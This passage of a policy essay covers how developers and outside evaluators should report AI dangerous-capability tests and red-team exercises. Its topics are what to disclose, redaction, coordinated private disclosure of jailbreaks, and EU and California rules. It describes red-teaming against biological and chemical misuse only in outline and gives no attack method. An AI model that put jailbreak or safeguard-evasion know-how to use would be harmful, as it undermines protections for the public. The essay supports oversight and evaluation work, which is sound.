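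Outside evaluators also publish useful details. SecureBio stated at the start of its GPT-5.5 results that it had tested two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Readers can tell from this that the testers had about a week and that the results don't show whether the filter works. SecureBio has also published reports independently of the developers it assesses, so a developer can't simply quote the favourable parts. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, lists the developer's claims about the model's general abilities next to CAISI's own results.

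Disclosing a trial's weaknesses doesn't help if the developer ignores them when drawing conclusions. Reflection acknowledged that its trial of Beam with novices was small and that the results were not statistically significant and were affected by an outlier, but still concluded that the model offers novices no material uplift. Those weaknesses are reasons not to draw that conclusion.

A common format would make such problems easier to notice. NTI's group of evaluators plans a shared template with fields for assumptions, uncertainty and the decision that a result should inform. The group also points out that a full description can show that two evaluators used different settings, but can't establish that their tests measured the same ability.

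### What a red-team report should add

The first version of STREAM leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies because their methods need further criteria. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice and recommend borrowing from clinical trial reporting rules. They want researchers to explain how they chose the task and to flag compromises, such as using a harmless substitute for a dangerous organism. Many of the practitioners they interviewed strongly doubted that planning an attack on paper is a good proxy for a realistic one.

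A red team has no fixed list of questions to describe, so its report should include:

- the threat models and subjects in scope, and the reasons for leaving others out
- every configuration, with its safeguards and the dates of testing
- the hours spent on each subject and configuration, as well as the total
- the testers' professions, languages and ties to the developer
- the kinds of method they tried, the number of attempts with each, and how they judged success
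- what they left untested, and why they stopped.

The reason a team stopped testing is easy to overlook. A team that stopped because the release date arrived may still have had promising ideas to try, so its failure to find a dangerous capability is weaker evidence that the model lacks one than the same result from a team that had run out of ideas.

Developers have little incentive to list what they left untested, but some gaps are public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, but ran no evaluations of chemical risk. Readers need both facts, because the first makes the biology results more relevant to the public model and the second means those results should not be applied to chemical weapons.

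### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose a model report contains the sentence "Testing found no significant risk." A reader can't tell whether "testing" lasted a day or a month. "Significant" could mean serious or statistically significant. "Risk" is also the wrong word, because, as NTI points out, capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies don't directly measure biological risk. An honest version, with invented details, might read:

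> From 2 to 20 March, two virologists, two chemists and two security specialists spent 410 hours trying to get help with biological and chemical weapons from version 3.1, with the safeguards customers get. They made 640 attempts in English, using five kinds of jailbreak and giving the model no tools. Independent experts read 600 of the answers and found none that would help a novice past a difficult step. The team lost the other 40 to a software fault. It stopped because of the release date and still had ideas to try. It did not test other languages, images, agents, or radiological and nuclear subjects. This result does not show what the model could do without its safeguards, and it no longer applies if the developer changes the model or its filters, or adds a tool.

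With these numbers, readers can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, which they could not do from the original sentence. If the 600 clean attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate for similar attempts below 0.5%. But six people made them, or about 100 each. If the correlation between one tester's attempts is 0.2, the rough formula for correlated attempts makes the 600 equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

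The last line specifies when the result expires. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. This would prevent a developer from citing the March result for a product it had changed in June.

Little in the longer version would help an attacker. The list of untested areas might suggest where to look, but a determined attacker would probably try other languages anyway. If the testers had found a specific weakness they didn't have time to pursue, they should describe it privately to the developer and leave it out of the public report.

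### What to withhold, and from whom

ISED recommends openness by default but distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Each needs different details. One way to divide them would be:

| Detail | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Number, format and one redacted example | All of them | Enough to understand the failures |
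| Jailbreaks | General kinds tried and how often they worked | Full method | Full method and transcripts |
| Subject with weak safeguards | A label | Its name | Its name |
| Dangerous answers | How many, and how serious | Full text, if needed to check the grading | Full text, if needed for a repair |

Evaluators sometimes need to show the developer less than they show the government, because the developer could train its next model on the test questions. Published questions could end up in any company's training data. ISED therefore suggests keeping a large share of each test private, even when the questions are harmless.

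**Redacted examples** show what a test is like without revealing its dangerous content. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the organism, the property in question and the steps of the answer. Readers can still see that the question asked for a detailed procedure, that it was of about average difficulty for the test, and roughly how much of the answer is missing. A single example also reveals very little of the test to developers who might train on it.

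Redaction prevents readers from judging whether the hidden step would stop an attacker. It can also hide embarrassing material as easily as dangerous material. A report should mark each removal and give a general reason for it, so that readers can at least tell a security concern from a commercial one.

Third-party confirmation deals with part of this problem. Under STREAM, a developer doesn't lose marks for withholding a sensitive detail if it shares that detail with an independent body, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement about it. The wording of the statement matters, because "An outside institute reviewed our methods" could describe a one-hour meeting. "The institute read all 48 questions and 60 transcripts, and agrees that the test could have detected this ability" would be much stronger evidence.

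Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and only experts can interpret them. They propose a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators. The outside body should also be free to object in public if the redactions change the report's meaning, a right similar to one METR had at Anthropic.

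Disclosing safeguard failures privately first follows the practice of coordinated disclosure in computer security. ISED advises evaluators to send jailbreak methods securely to the developer or a trusted government body, and to keep anything that would help attackers out of public reports. The evaluator can still publish that the safeguards failed, how serious the failure was and whether the developer repaired it. If the evaluator published nothing, the developer could keep the failure secret indefinitely and continue to advertise the safeguards.

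Evaluators can often convey how serious a finding is without explaining the method. SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards reliably completed one hazardous task, using a known method that was inconvenient in practice. Readers can learn from this that the ability is real and that the model did not invent a new kind of attack, without getting instructions for carrying one out.

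If reports refer to a problem by a label and keep the same label over time, readers can see whether developers have fixed it without learning exactly what it is. The BioTIER researchers did something similar by leaving their weakest theme unnamed. Labels for companies, like the letters GAO gave the four platforms it tested, are harder to justify because they keep customers from avoiding the weakest product, though they may also keep attackers from choosing it. An evaluator that uses them should at least tell each company which label is its own.

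### Duties to test and publish

Some of these practices are now legal duties for large developers, while others are only promises.

| Arrangement | Status | Main duty | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Test the most capable general-purpose models, and document adversarial testing | The AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each such model | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
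| California's SB 53 | Binding law | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The public, with some reports going only to the state |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | No promise to publish |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a safety report, normally before release. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive material from the summary. EU officials may therefore know far more about a test than the public does.

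California relies more on publication. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or require developers to use outside evaluators. A fairly short summary could therefore satisfy it and still omit most of what STREAM requires.

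SB 53 sensibly lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a legal reason to be more precise than writing "no significant risk" after a few days of testing.

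California added to these rules in September 2026 with laws that create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The governor's office describes them as the first US standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The Assure Act, which is still a bill, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

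Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to five. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

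The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its December promise by signing a contract, before the auditor had examined any models. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI*, observes that policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators who work on behalf of the companies they assess. None of the Accord's five commitments is to publish what those evaluators find, so the public may not learn it.

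The separate US scheme for reviewing models before release is also voluntary, and the government kept its rules private when it completed them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on the government to release the rules, arguing that Congress needed them to write its own and that the public must be able to oversee the reviews. Without the rules, a reader who learns that a model was reviewed can't tell which dangers the government tested for or what result would have worried it.
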